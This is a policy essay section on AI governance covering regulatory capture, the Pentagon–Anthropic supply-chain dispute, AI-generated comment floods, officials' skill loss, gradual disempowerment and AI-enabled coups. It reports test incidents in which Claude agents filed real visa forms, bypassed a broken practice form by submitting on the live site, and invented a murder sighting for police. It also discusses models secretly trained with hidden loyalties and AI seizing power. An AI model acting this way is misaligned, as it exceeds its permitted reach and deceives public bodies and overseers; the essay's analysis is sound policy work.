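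American law has similar limits. A former official may never represent a company before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, that the official worked on personally. Senior officials must also wait a year before lobbying their old agency. But these rules generally don't stop a tester from joining the company whose model they tested, or from advising its lobbyists in private.

These moves have an innocent explanation. Few people know how to test a frontier model, and most of them learned at a developer or an organization that works with one. If a government refused to hire these people, its testers would understand less and companies could mislead them more easily.

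Nobody has measured whether the prospect of an industry job leads AI testers to soften their findings, but economists have studied other agencies. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues found mostly the opposite at the Securities and Exchange Commission, where lawyers who later joined private law firms had tended to pursue tougher cases. A lawyer can impress future employers by winning, and a tester might do the same by finding a flaw that everyone else had missed, provided the agency publishes the finding and names the tester.

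The usual safeguard is a waiting period before an official can take a job in industry, but the official gives up income during the wait. A tester on the top general federal salary of $195,200 who could earn $500,000 in industry would lose about $610,000 over two years. Many would refuse the government job as a result. An agency could instead bar departing testers from industry jobs for a few months, pay them during that time, and keep anyone negotiating a job with a developer away from that developer's models. Wei and colleagues recommend stronger ethics and transparency requirements and more technical expertise inside government.

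### Who explains the models

*Law Proofing the Future* warns that regulators often depend on the dominant AI companies for technical explanations. Where testing is voluntary, the company also controls access to the model. An agency might then soften a harsh report, without anyone asking it to, for fear of losing early access to the next model.

This worry is plausible, but the public evidence for it is thin. Some developers withheld models from Britain's institute in 2024, and in 2026 the White House asked two companies to withhold theirs, but neither case is known to have been punishment for a bad finding. The institute reported that it had got around the safeguards of every system it tested, and companies kept providing models. But an agency that quietly softened a report would leave little trace, so the lack of known cases isn't very reassuring.

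Companies also supply information through public comments on proposed federal rules. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested a common theory that industry overwhelms regulators with technical evidence. They collected comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, removed short comments and mass mailings, and used language models to extract every source cited in the remaining 2,664 comments.

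Businesses cited fewer sources than universities, civil society groups and other government bodies. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and about eight times as many research articles. About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, but self-citation was no more common among businesses than in other groups. Only 38 organizations, from several sectors, accounted for more than half of all self-citations. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through information.

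However, the study counts citations, which are a poor measure of the advantage that matters most here, a company's knowledge of its own models. A company can describe how its unreleased model behaves without citing anyone, and nobody else can correct it. Tran and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know how the comments affected regulators or what the many cited websites contained. Companies can also make their case in private meetings, which a study of comments doesn't cover.

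Even when an agency publicly responds to a comment, the comment may have had little influence. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text, according to Tran and colleagues. Love argues that agencies often acknowledge comments to protect a rule in court.

A legal right of access would remove much of the company's leverage. The EU's AI Office can demand a model's weights and internal records, so a company that responded to a bad report by withholding its next model from the office would be breaking the law. Officials would still need to understand what they receive, so Wei and colleagues also want independent funding for outside experts who could challenge a company's explanation.

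### The government as a customer

Governments also buy AI from the companies they regulate. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, 20 times what Congress gave the testing center for 2026. Agencies that use a frontier model can do their work better, and they learn how it behaves in practice, but they also come to depend on it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* calls this risk infrastructural capture and asks who builds and maintains the systems that agencies rely on.

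The Pentagon's leaders wanted Anthropic's Claude models gone, but they allowed up to 180 days to remove them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a dangerous model immediately. If that model ran the government's cyber defenses, other departments would probably press the Secretary to wait. No such case is on record, but judging by the Pentagon's 180-day allowance, a sudden suspension would probably be disruptive.

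The dependence can also work against the company. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025. It later insisted on using the model for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to keep its prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the chronology from a court opinion. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms on 24 February 2026. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

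The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth labeled the company a supply chain risk. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the government had previously reserved that label for foreign adversaries. The designation required military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic, so the company risked losing far more than its own contract.

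The Pentagon had serious reasons for its original demand. An army can't easily plan an operation around a model that might refuse a request, and an elected government has a stronger claim than a supplier to decide how its forces fight. But the Pentagon could have acted on these concerns by buying a different model.

The formal notices relied on two laws, and the courts have so far disagreed about the results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under one law as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes her as accepting that the Pentagon was "free to select the AI vendor of its choice", but she objected to the sweeping penalties. She noted that days before calling Anthropic a risk, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to force it to supply its technology,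 which made little sense if he feared sabotage.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department needed. The judges saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for the department, but this ruling doesn't bar the company from the rest of the government.

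The courts' technical findings can be reconciled. Lin found that Anthropic had no secret access to models already running in national security systems, while the appeals court was concerned with restrictions that Anthropic builds into a model. A company that cannot access an installed model can still decide what the next version will refuse to do.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority's reading of the law could cover every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive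 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The ultimatum and the penalties are documented, and one court has found that the government meant to punish the company. It isn't known whether other developers have since loosened their restrictions to avoid similar treatment. Comparing their government contracts from before and after February would help answer this. The question matters for state laws such as SB 53 because companies have less reason to write a restriction into their safety frameworks if a powerful customer can punish them for keeping it.

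A fair hearing before any designation would be a useful safeguard. Lin found that Anthropic had no chance to respond, and that the Pentagon had misunderstandings about its technology that the company could have "readily dispelled". The appeals court's majority thought a hearing would not have changed the decision. Congress could require notice, a chance to reply and a technical review by another agency, except in an emergency. Agencies could reduce the opposite risk, dependence on one company, by keeping a second supplier and practicing switching to it.

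### Telling capture from cooperation

Companies reply that rules written without them would be worse and that some of them have asked for more regulation. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would let a judge halt a dangerous model, and OpenAI wants a stronger testing center. Most duties in frontier laws apply only to companies with large revenues, which weakens the suspicion that large companies support these laws to impose costs that small competitors can't afford. Such a law could still hurt a large rival that had spent less on safety.

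The essay *reverse regulatory capture* describes how industry can also use the fear of capture to oppose regulation. Capture could also come from professions that AI threatens. Ball expects doctors, lawyers, teachers and others to try to influence an AI regulator, perhaps to keep out products that would help the public.

A company's support for a rule is better evidence of good faith when the company has something to lose from the rule. Signing the voluntary White House Accord required little sacrifice. Supporting a law that could stop the company's most profitable release would be stronger evidence, especially if the company kept supporting the law after officials had used it against the company. If an agency treated similar incidents more leniently at companies that donated to politicians or hired the agency's staff, that would suggest regulatory capture.

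The campaign to displace state laws is documented pressure on government, but so far it meets only part of Carpenter's test for capture. Leading the Future wants federal rules instead of state ones and has spent tens of millions of dollars on elections, so its aim and its efforts are clear. But Congress has not given it what it wants.

New York's RAISE Act is a harder case. Between the first version and the final law, legislators dropped the outside audits and narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. These changes favored developers, but the published texts don't show who asked for them or why. Legislators may have wanted to match California's law so that companies could follow one set of rules. The drafts companies sent in, records of their meetings with the governor's staff, and the staff's notes could show whether officials had their own reasons for the changes.

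## 2025–2026: How AI systems could overload or hollow out government

AI systems can weaken a public body even if no company is trying to influence it. People and AI agents can send it more text than its staff can read. Officials who hand their work to AI may lose the skill to judge the results. A state that can run on AI may have less reason to answer to the citizens who pay for it or the officials who carry out its orders. Public bodies in Britain and the United States have reported overload. Researchers have measured a loss of skill among doctors and weaker learning among programmers, but there is little evidence about officials. The loss of citizens' leverage is still a forecast.

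### From form letters to original ones

Governments had to deal with mass-produced messages before language models could write them. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments on its plan to change the rules on net neutrality, which limit how internet providers may treat different websites. A campaign against net neutrality generated more than 8 million of the comments, and a college student who supported net neutrality generated 7 million with a script. The manipulation was easy to spot because only 6 percent of the comments were unique.

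A language model can word every message differently. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators' offices would notice AI-written letters, an experiment they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control and taxes. Kreps and Kriner trained GPT-3, OpenAI's best language model at the time, on these letters and had it write more. They then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, alternating between human and AI letters, and counted the replies.

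Legislators answered the AI letters only about two percentage points less often than human-written ones, a difference of roughly 320 replies if GPT-3 wrote half of the emails. Response rates were almost identical on guns and health care, but about four points lower for the AI letters on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. Mistakes sometimes revealed that GPT-3 had written a letter, as when "Rebecca Johnson" introduced herself as a single father.

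A reply doesn't prove that anyone believed the letter, let alone that a legislator changed a vote. The experiment tested whether a machine-written letter could pass as a constituent's, but because each legislator got only four or five emails, it could not show what happens when thousands arrive at once.

### The vote on gas furnaces

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, voted on fees for new gas furnaces and water heaters. Its board usually gets no more than five comments on an item. This time it received more than 20,000 opposing emails through CiviClick, a company that sells AI tools for advocacy campaigns, according to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The board rejected the fees 7 to 5.

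The district's cybersecurity staff asked a small sample of the senders whether they had written the emails. Five answered, and three knew nothing about the emails sent in their names. CiviClick denies sending any email without consent or using AI to fabricate messages, and it is unclear how the campaign used AI. Five answers are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 emails were false.

The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) concludes that the flood "seemingly worked". People inside the agency agreed that it had influenced the board. But the consultant behind the campaign says that almost 40 local governments also opposed the fees, and a federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge. The emails may have changed the result, though nobody has shown that they did.

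Kreps and Kriner suggested using software to detect machine-written text, which researchers had found to be almost 90 percent accurate. Suppose AI wrote half of 20,000 comments and the software is right 90 percent of the time about both human and AI writing. It would wrongly flag 1,000 comments written by people and miss 1,000 written by AI. It also wouldn't establish whether the sender exists or agrees with the message. Someone who asks a chatbot to put their real opinion into good English is still a constituent, so it is better to contact a large random sample of senders, as the district tried to do on a small scale.

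Comment totals can mislead even without AI. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) describes how anyone could inflate the count on the US government's comment website, because the form asked how many people a commenter represented and accepted any answer up to 999,999. Marcum and Haddad tried this on one proposal, and its count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a controversial plan for research grants when the true number was about 164,000. The government removed the question from the form in September 2026.

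*How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) points out that the law on rulemaking doesn't require federal agencies to consider how many comments they receive. The substance of each distinct argument matters instead. That protects agencies against form letters but less against a language model that produces thousands of different technical objections, since a court may overturn a rule if the agency ignored an important one. If the proposed Under Secretary for AI Security received 20,000 distinct comments on a draft rule, reading each for ten minutes would occupy about ten people for two months, and the FRONTIER Act would allow only 180 days for the whole process.

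### Longer complaints

British public bodies report a less deliberate kind of overload. Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026) summarizes figures that the Guardian published in November. Deborah Evans, who heads an association of council lawyers, says complaints to councils used to be about two pages long and are now typically about ten times that. A caseworker for a Labour MP estimates that AI plays some part in half the emails her office receives. Chatbots tend to turn a complaint about a missed bin collection into a legal claim, sometimes citing foreign law or nonexistent cases.

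When complaints average 20 pages instead of two, a council that gets 1,000 a year has to read 20,000 pages instead of 2,000. Councils get no extra money for this.

The number of cases has grown much less than their length. Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom of information requests in the year to spring 2026, only 5 percent above the previous peak. Haines reports in *Watchdog 'stretched to limit' amid deluge of complaints* that the Welsh public services ombudsman received 3,500 complaints, up 10 percent. The ombudsman's legal director blamed AI tools for part of the increase, saying they misinform people about the ombudsman's powers and prompt them to complain before raising the problem with the public body.

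Employment tribunals received 14,000 new claims from individuals between April and June 2026, 28 percent more than a year earlier. This is the largest of these increases, but none of the figures separates the effect of AI from other causes such as layoffs. Lawyers quoted in Personnel Today's *Employment lawyers voice AI fears on tribunal claims* noticed more AI-written claims in 2025, when the tribunals' backlog was already growing quickly. The evidence that AI contributes to the increases comes mainly from staff who recognize its style.

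Some of the extra work is also a benefit, because chatbots help people who could never afford a lawyer to state valid complaints. Britain's Information Commissioner has told authorities that requests drafted with AI still count, though they can refuse some repeated or coordinated ones. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* lists other responses that organizations are considering, such as word limits, fixed forms and using AI to summarize what arrives. Word limits seem the best place to start because they cost little, address length, which has grown most, and don't stop anyone from complaining.

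### Applications that nobody wanted to make

According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, researchers in Berlin and at two AI governance organizations use the term "agentic flooding" for AI-made requests that overwhelm public bodies. In the British cases, a person usually wanted something, but AI agents can also send requests that nobody wanted to make.

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had submitted forms to outside organizations, including government agencies, during tests. The State Department said that Anthropic's agents had filed 20 visa applications through the department's public website. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that officials did not process them because all were incomplete. Accounts of the dates conflict. MeriTalk (2026), citing the New York Times, places all 20 between May and August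 2026, while PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) cites a State Department official as saying that 19 dated from August 2025 and one from May 2026.

PJ Media also describes a test that shows how such a mistake can happen. A model was supposed to fill out a practice version of a government form, but it didn't work, so the model found the real website and submitted the form there. Anthropic did not identify the agency, so this may not have been one of the visa cases.

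During a test in July, another Claude model came across a website asking for information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It invented a sighting near the crime scene and submitted it. A spam filter stopped the message before it reached detectives. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, almost three months after the test.

Twenty incomplete forms are no burden for a department that handles millions of applications. It is more worrying that Anthropic took months to find some of the submissions in its own records. An agency can reject an incomplete form automatically, but a more capable AI agent could fill in every field with plausible details, and an official might then spend hours on a fictitious case. This would be a new kind of harm, and these incidents don't establish how common it will become.

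Anthropic has since restricted some of its models' internet access during testing. The White House's Super Intelligence Force announced that companies must notify anyone affected by such incidents and repair the harm, but named no penalty. California's SB 53 would not have required a report on most of these submissions, nor would it have covered the agent that reached Australia's Medicare portal. If developers had to report, within a few days, any unauthorized submission made to a public body, that body could check its files before an official acted on a false submission.

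### Officials who only check the work

Overload gives officials a good reason to use AI themselves, and some governments want to use it for much more than sorting mail. The US Department of Transportation plans to have Google's Gemini draft federal regulations, according to *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026), which relies on reporting by ProPublica. Officials there apparently expect AI to do 80 to 90 percent of the work. The department's chief lawyer said the aim was "good enough" and that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes.

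Ascher's main objection is that courts can strike down a rule that contains factual errors or poor reasoning, so a quick draft may lead to years of litigation for the department. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that former federal officials have given the same warning.

Staff at the department also fear that they would become proofreaders. An official who writes a rule has to read the evidence and notices where it is weak, while someone who checks a finished, confidently worded draft may not know what it left out. Experienced officials can still catch many errors because they have written rules themselves. If their successors never do, in ten years the agency may have nobody who can tell a good draft from a bad one. This is a prediction, since the department's plan is too recent for anyone to have measured such a loss there.

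Studies of other professions make it plausible that officials who rely on AI would lose some of their own skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4 percent of patients before the tool was introduced and in 22.4 percent a few months afterward. The study was not randomized, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain part of the drop.

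Shen and Tamkin (2026), in research for Anthropic, did randomly assign 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the programmers with AI scored 50 percent on average and the others 67 percent. Some who asked the assistant for explanations as well as code learned more. The quiz measured learning during one short task rather than the loss of an existing skill. But learning also matters for a government hiring young engineers to test AI models, because they need to learn how testing works, and an assistant that does it for them could keep them from learning it.

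Staff at a frontier AI regulator may need AI to search the thousands of pages of logs that a developer hands over, and the best tool may come from that developer. They would then rely on the company's model to find the company's mistakes. Using a competitor's model would help, as would having staff read a random sample of the logs without AI.

### Whether AI destroys institutions

Hartzog and Silbey, law professors at Boston University, consider such losses unavoidable with current AI in *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026). They use "institutions" to mean the rule of law, universities and a free press, which depend on people who acquire expertise, make decisions they can explain, and challenge one another. They argue that AI erodes expertise, cuts decisions short and isolates people from each other, and they call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions".

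Stanford CIS's *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* argues that AI usually damages democratic institutions while working exactly as intended, so the argument doesn't depend on criminals or careless officials. It covers older prediction and decision tools as well as chatbots. A benefits office that lets software decide cases may work faster, but claimants have nobody to argue with and new officials don't learn how to weigh an unusual case.

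The argument describes convincingly what can go wrong, but its claim that institutions will die is less convincing because an office can choose how it uses AI. Officials could decide each case first and then use AI to look for mistakes, which would keep them in practice and still give claimants a person to question. Hartzog and Silbey would have to show that offices can't keep to such an arrangement, perhaps because managers under pressure to save money will always stop having officials decide first. The Transportation Department's plan suggests that some managers will do so.

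Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of large language models, calls the paper lucid and powerful. But in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, he says its title should refer to generative AI, because the critique applies to current approaches and not to every possible one. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, praises the focus on institutions but expects that even people unenthusiastic about AI will disagree with much of the paper.

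### What trials among civil servants measured

Supporters of AI in government expect it to free officials from routine work. In late 2024, Britain's Government Digital Service gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 civil servants, who estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. Over a year of 220 working days, that comes to about 95 hours, or nearly 13 working days.

The Department for Business and Trade ran a smaller trial with 1,000 licenses in the same months and looked more closely at the work. Most users were satisfied with Copilot. Staff who had it summarized reports faster and better than those who didn't. They made presentations faster but less well, and analyzed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive.

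The two trials don't necessarily conflict, because people can save time on an email and spend it on something that nobody measures. But people are also poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 experiment by the testing organization METR, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them 20 percent faster. The AI tools they used are now old, but the gap is a reason to distrust surveys in which users report that AI saves them time.

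Comparison groups give a better estimate. In an evaluation published in early 2026, the Department for Work and Pensions compared staff who had Copilot with staff who did not and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day, though this still relied on self-reports. Pennsylvania's state government found a saving of 95 minutes a day among 175 employees using ChatGPT, but it counted only the days they used it, and a small group of interested volunteers is unlikely to represent the whole workforce.

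AI has also helped governments handle the overload it causes. The British government's Consult tool sorted more than 50,000 responses about water regulation in around two hours for £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results. Even at one minute per response, reading them all would have taken over 800 hours. The saving is worthwhile as long as the results are accurate. People who know that a machine will read their comments may write them to influence the machine, so agencies should keep checking a random sample by hand.

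In its pilots with frontier AI, the Government Cyber Unit counted the software vulnerabilities it addressed. This count is a more useful measure than minutes saved, but it doesn't show how many vulnerabilities staff would have found without AI.

These results support a modest version of the counterclaim. AI already helps officials with some tasks, and newer models should help with more tasks than Copilot did in 2024. But the trials lasted months and measured time, output and satisfaction. They were not designed to detect whether officials lose skills over several years. A government could test this by having some teams work without AI one week in ten and checking whether their unaided work gets worse.

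### When the state needs people less

Even a highly skilled government can stop serving its citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the state without a coup or a hostile AI system. States serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI becomes a cheaper substitute, states and companies that use it will outcompete those that don't, so even reluctant ones will have to adopt it. As states and companies need people less, they have less reason to consider what people want. Companies that own the AI could also gain influence over the state and the news, which would make it harder for citizens to reverse the change.

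In rich countries, about half of tax revenue comes from income taxes and social security contributions, mostly on wages. If AI did most of the work, governments would have to tax the companies that run it and might listen to them more than to voters. Some oil states have a similar problem, since a ruler who can live on oil revenue doesn't need to bargain with taxpayers. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government's source of income doesn't by itself determine how it treats its citizens.

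Kulveit and colleagues' argument works only if voters give up, or lose, powers that they still have. A fall in the value of labor would not be enough to cause this. Most pensioners no longer work, yet politicians take great care not to offend them because they vote. AI would also have to weaken elections, which is possible. For instance, it might let a government ignore the result because it no longer feared a strike or a mutiny.

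*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this account and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that gradual accounts assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption is open to doubt, because mass unemployment could lead to strikes, new laws or a recession, any of which might slow AI down. Kulveit and colleagues themselves think that regulation and international coordination could prevent the outcome, and no state has come close to running without human labor.

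The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are both strong and keep each other in check. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply this idea to AI in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*. They think AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks could give the state enough surveillance and control to overpower society, or give companies, criminals and private groups so much power that the state can no longer govern them.

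Part of the argument concerns officials' discretion. A caseworker can make an exception for a family that narrowly misses a deadline. If software decides all cases, the people who design it decide in advance which exceptions exist, and a minister can change thousands of decisions with one instruction. This makes government more consistent but removes many people who could object to an unfair policy.

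This framework doesn't predict which side will gain more. Cheap AI could help a tax office find fraud and help fraudsters hide it, and almost any outcome could fit one of the two dangers. Bullock, Hammond and Krier recommend institutions that combine AI with meaningful human oversight. Hartzog and Silbey's argument undercuts that remedy, because they expect AI to erode the expertise the overseers would need. The framework is still a useful warning for anyone who wants a stronger regulator. The expertise and access that let officials examine a dangerous model could also help a government misuse it, so the regulator's powers need limits that courts and legislators can enforce.

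### Seizing power without soldiers

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a faster way for citizens and officials to lose their leverage. Even dictators depend on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to run the government, and a coup can fail when enough of them refuse. Replacing them with AI could remove that obstacle. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of frontier AI projects, and that a coup could succeed even in an established democracy.

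"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three dangers. A leader could openly replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone could secretly train a model to serve their own interests and let others deploy it throughout the government. Or a few people could keep for themselves an AI system far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

The argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in such fields. The models that took over the simulated network of Britain's Zero Energy show great skill at hacking, but breaking into a simulated company is very different from controlling a country. Plotters would also need governments and armies to have already put AI in charge of important functions. Armies have strong military reasons to automate, but they have reasons to keep several people in control too, since an enemy or a rival officer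 could misuse a system that obeys one person. How far they automate is a political choice as well as a technical one.

One participant in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argued that a human coup would make it much easier for AI to take power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust AI to carry out the coup and couldn't easily use other people to supervise it. If so, the plotters have a reason to hesitate, and a test for hidden loyalties would protect against both dangers, since a tester may not know in advance whether a model serves a person or its own goals.

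Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, and outsiders to check models for secret loyalties. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows that a government may not accept a model that refuses some of its orders. But a model that follows every order from the top would carry out illegal orders that an official might have refused. As a compromise, Congress could set the limits by law, so that neither the supplier nor the president can change them alone.

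Auditors would need access to training data and records of who changed the model to check for secret loyalties. Brundage and colleagues reserve that access for their higher levels of auditing, and Illinois's audit rules don't require such a check. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois don't list the illegal seizure of power as a separate risk. Legislators could add it to the risks a safety framework must cover.

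They would also have to decide who does the checking. If a head of state is one of the likely plotters, testers who report only to the head of state can't be the sole safeguard. Auditors the developer chooses can't be the sole safeguard either. If a legislature's own experts could also see the results, a president or a company would find it harder to hide what a model had been trained to do.
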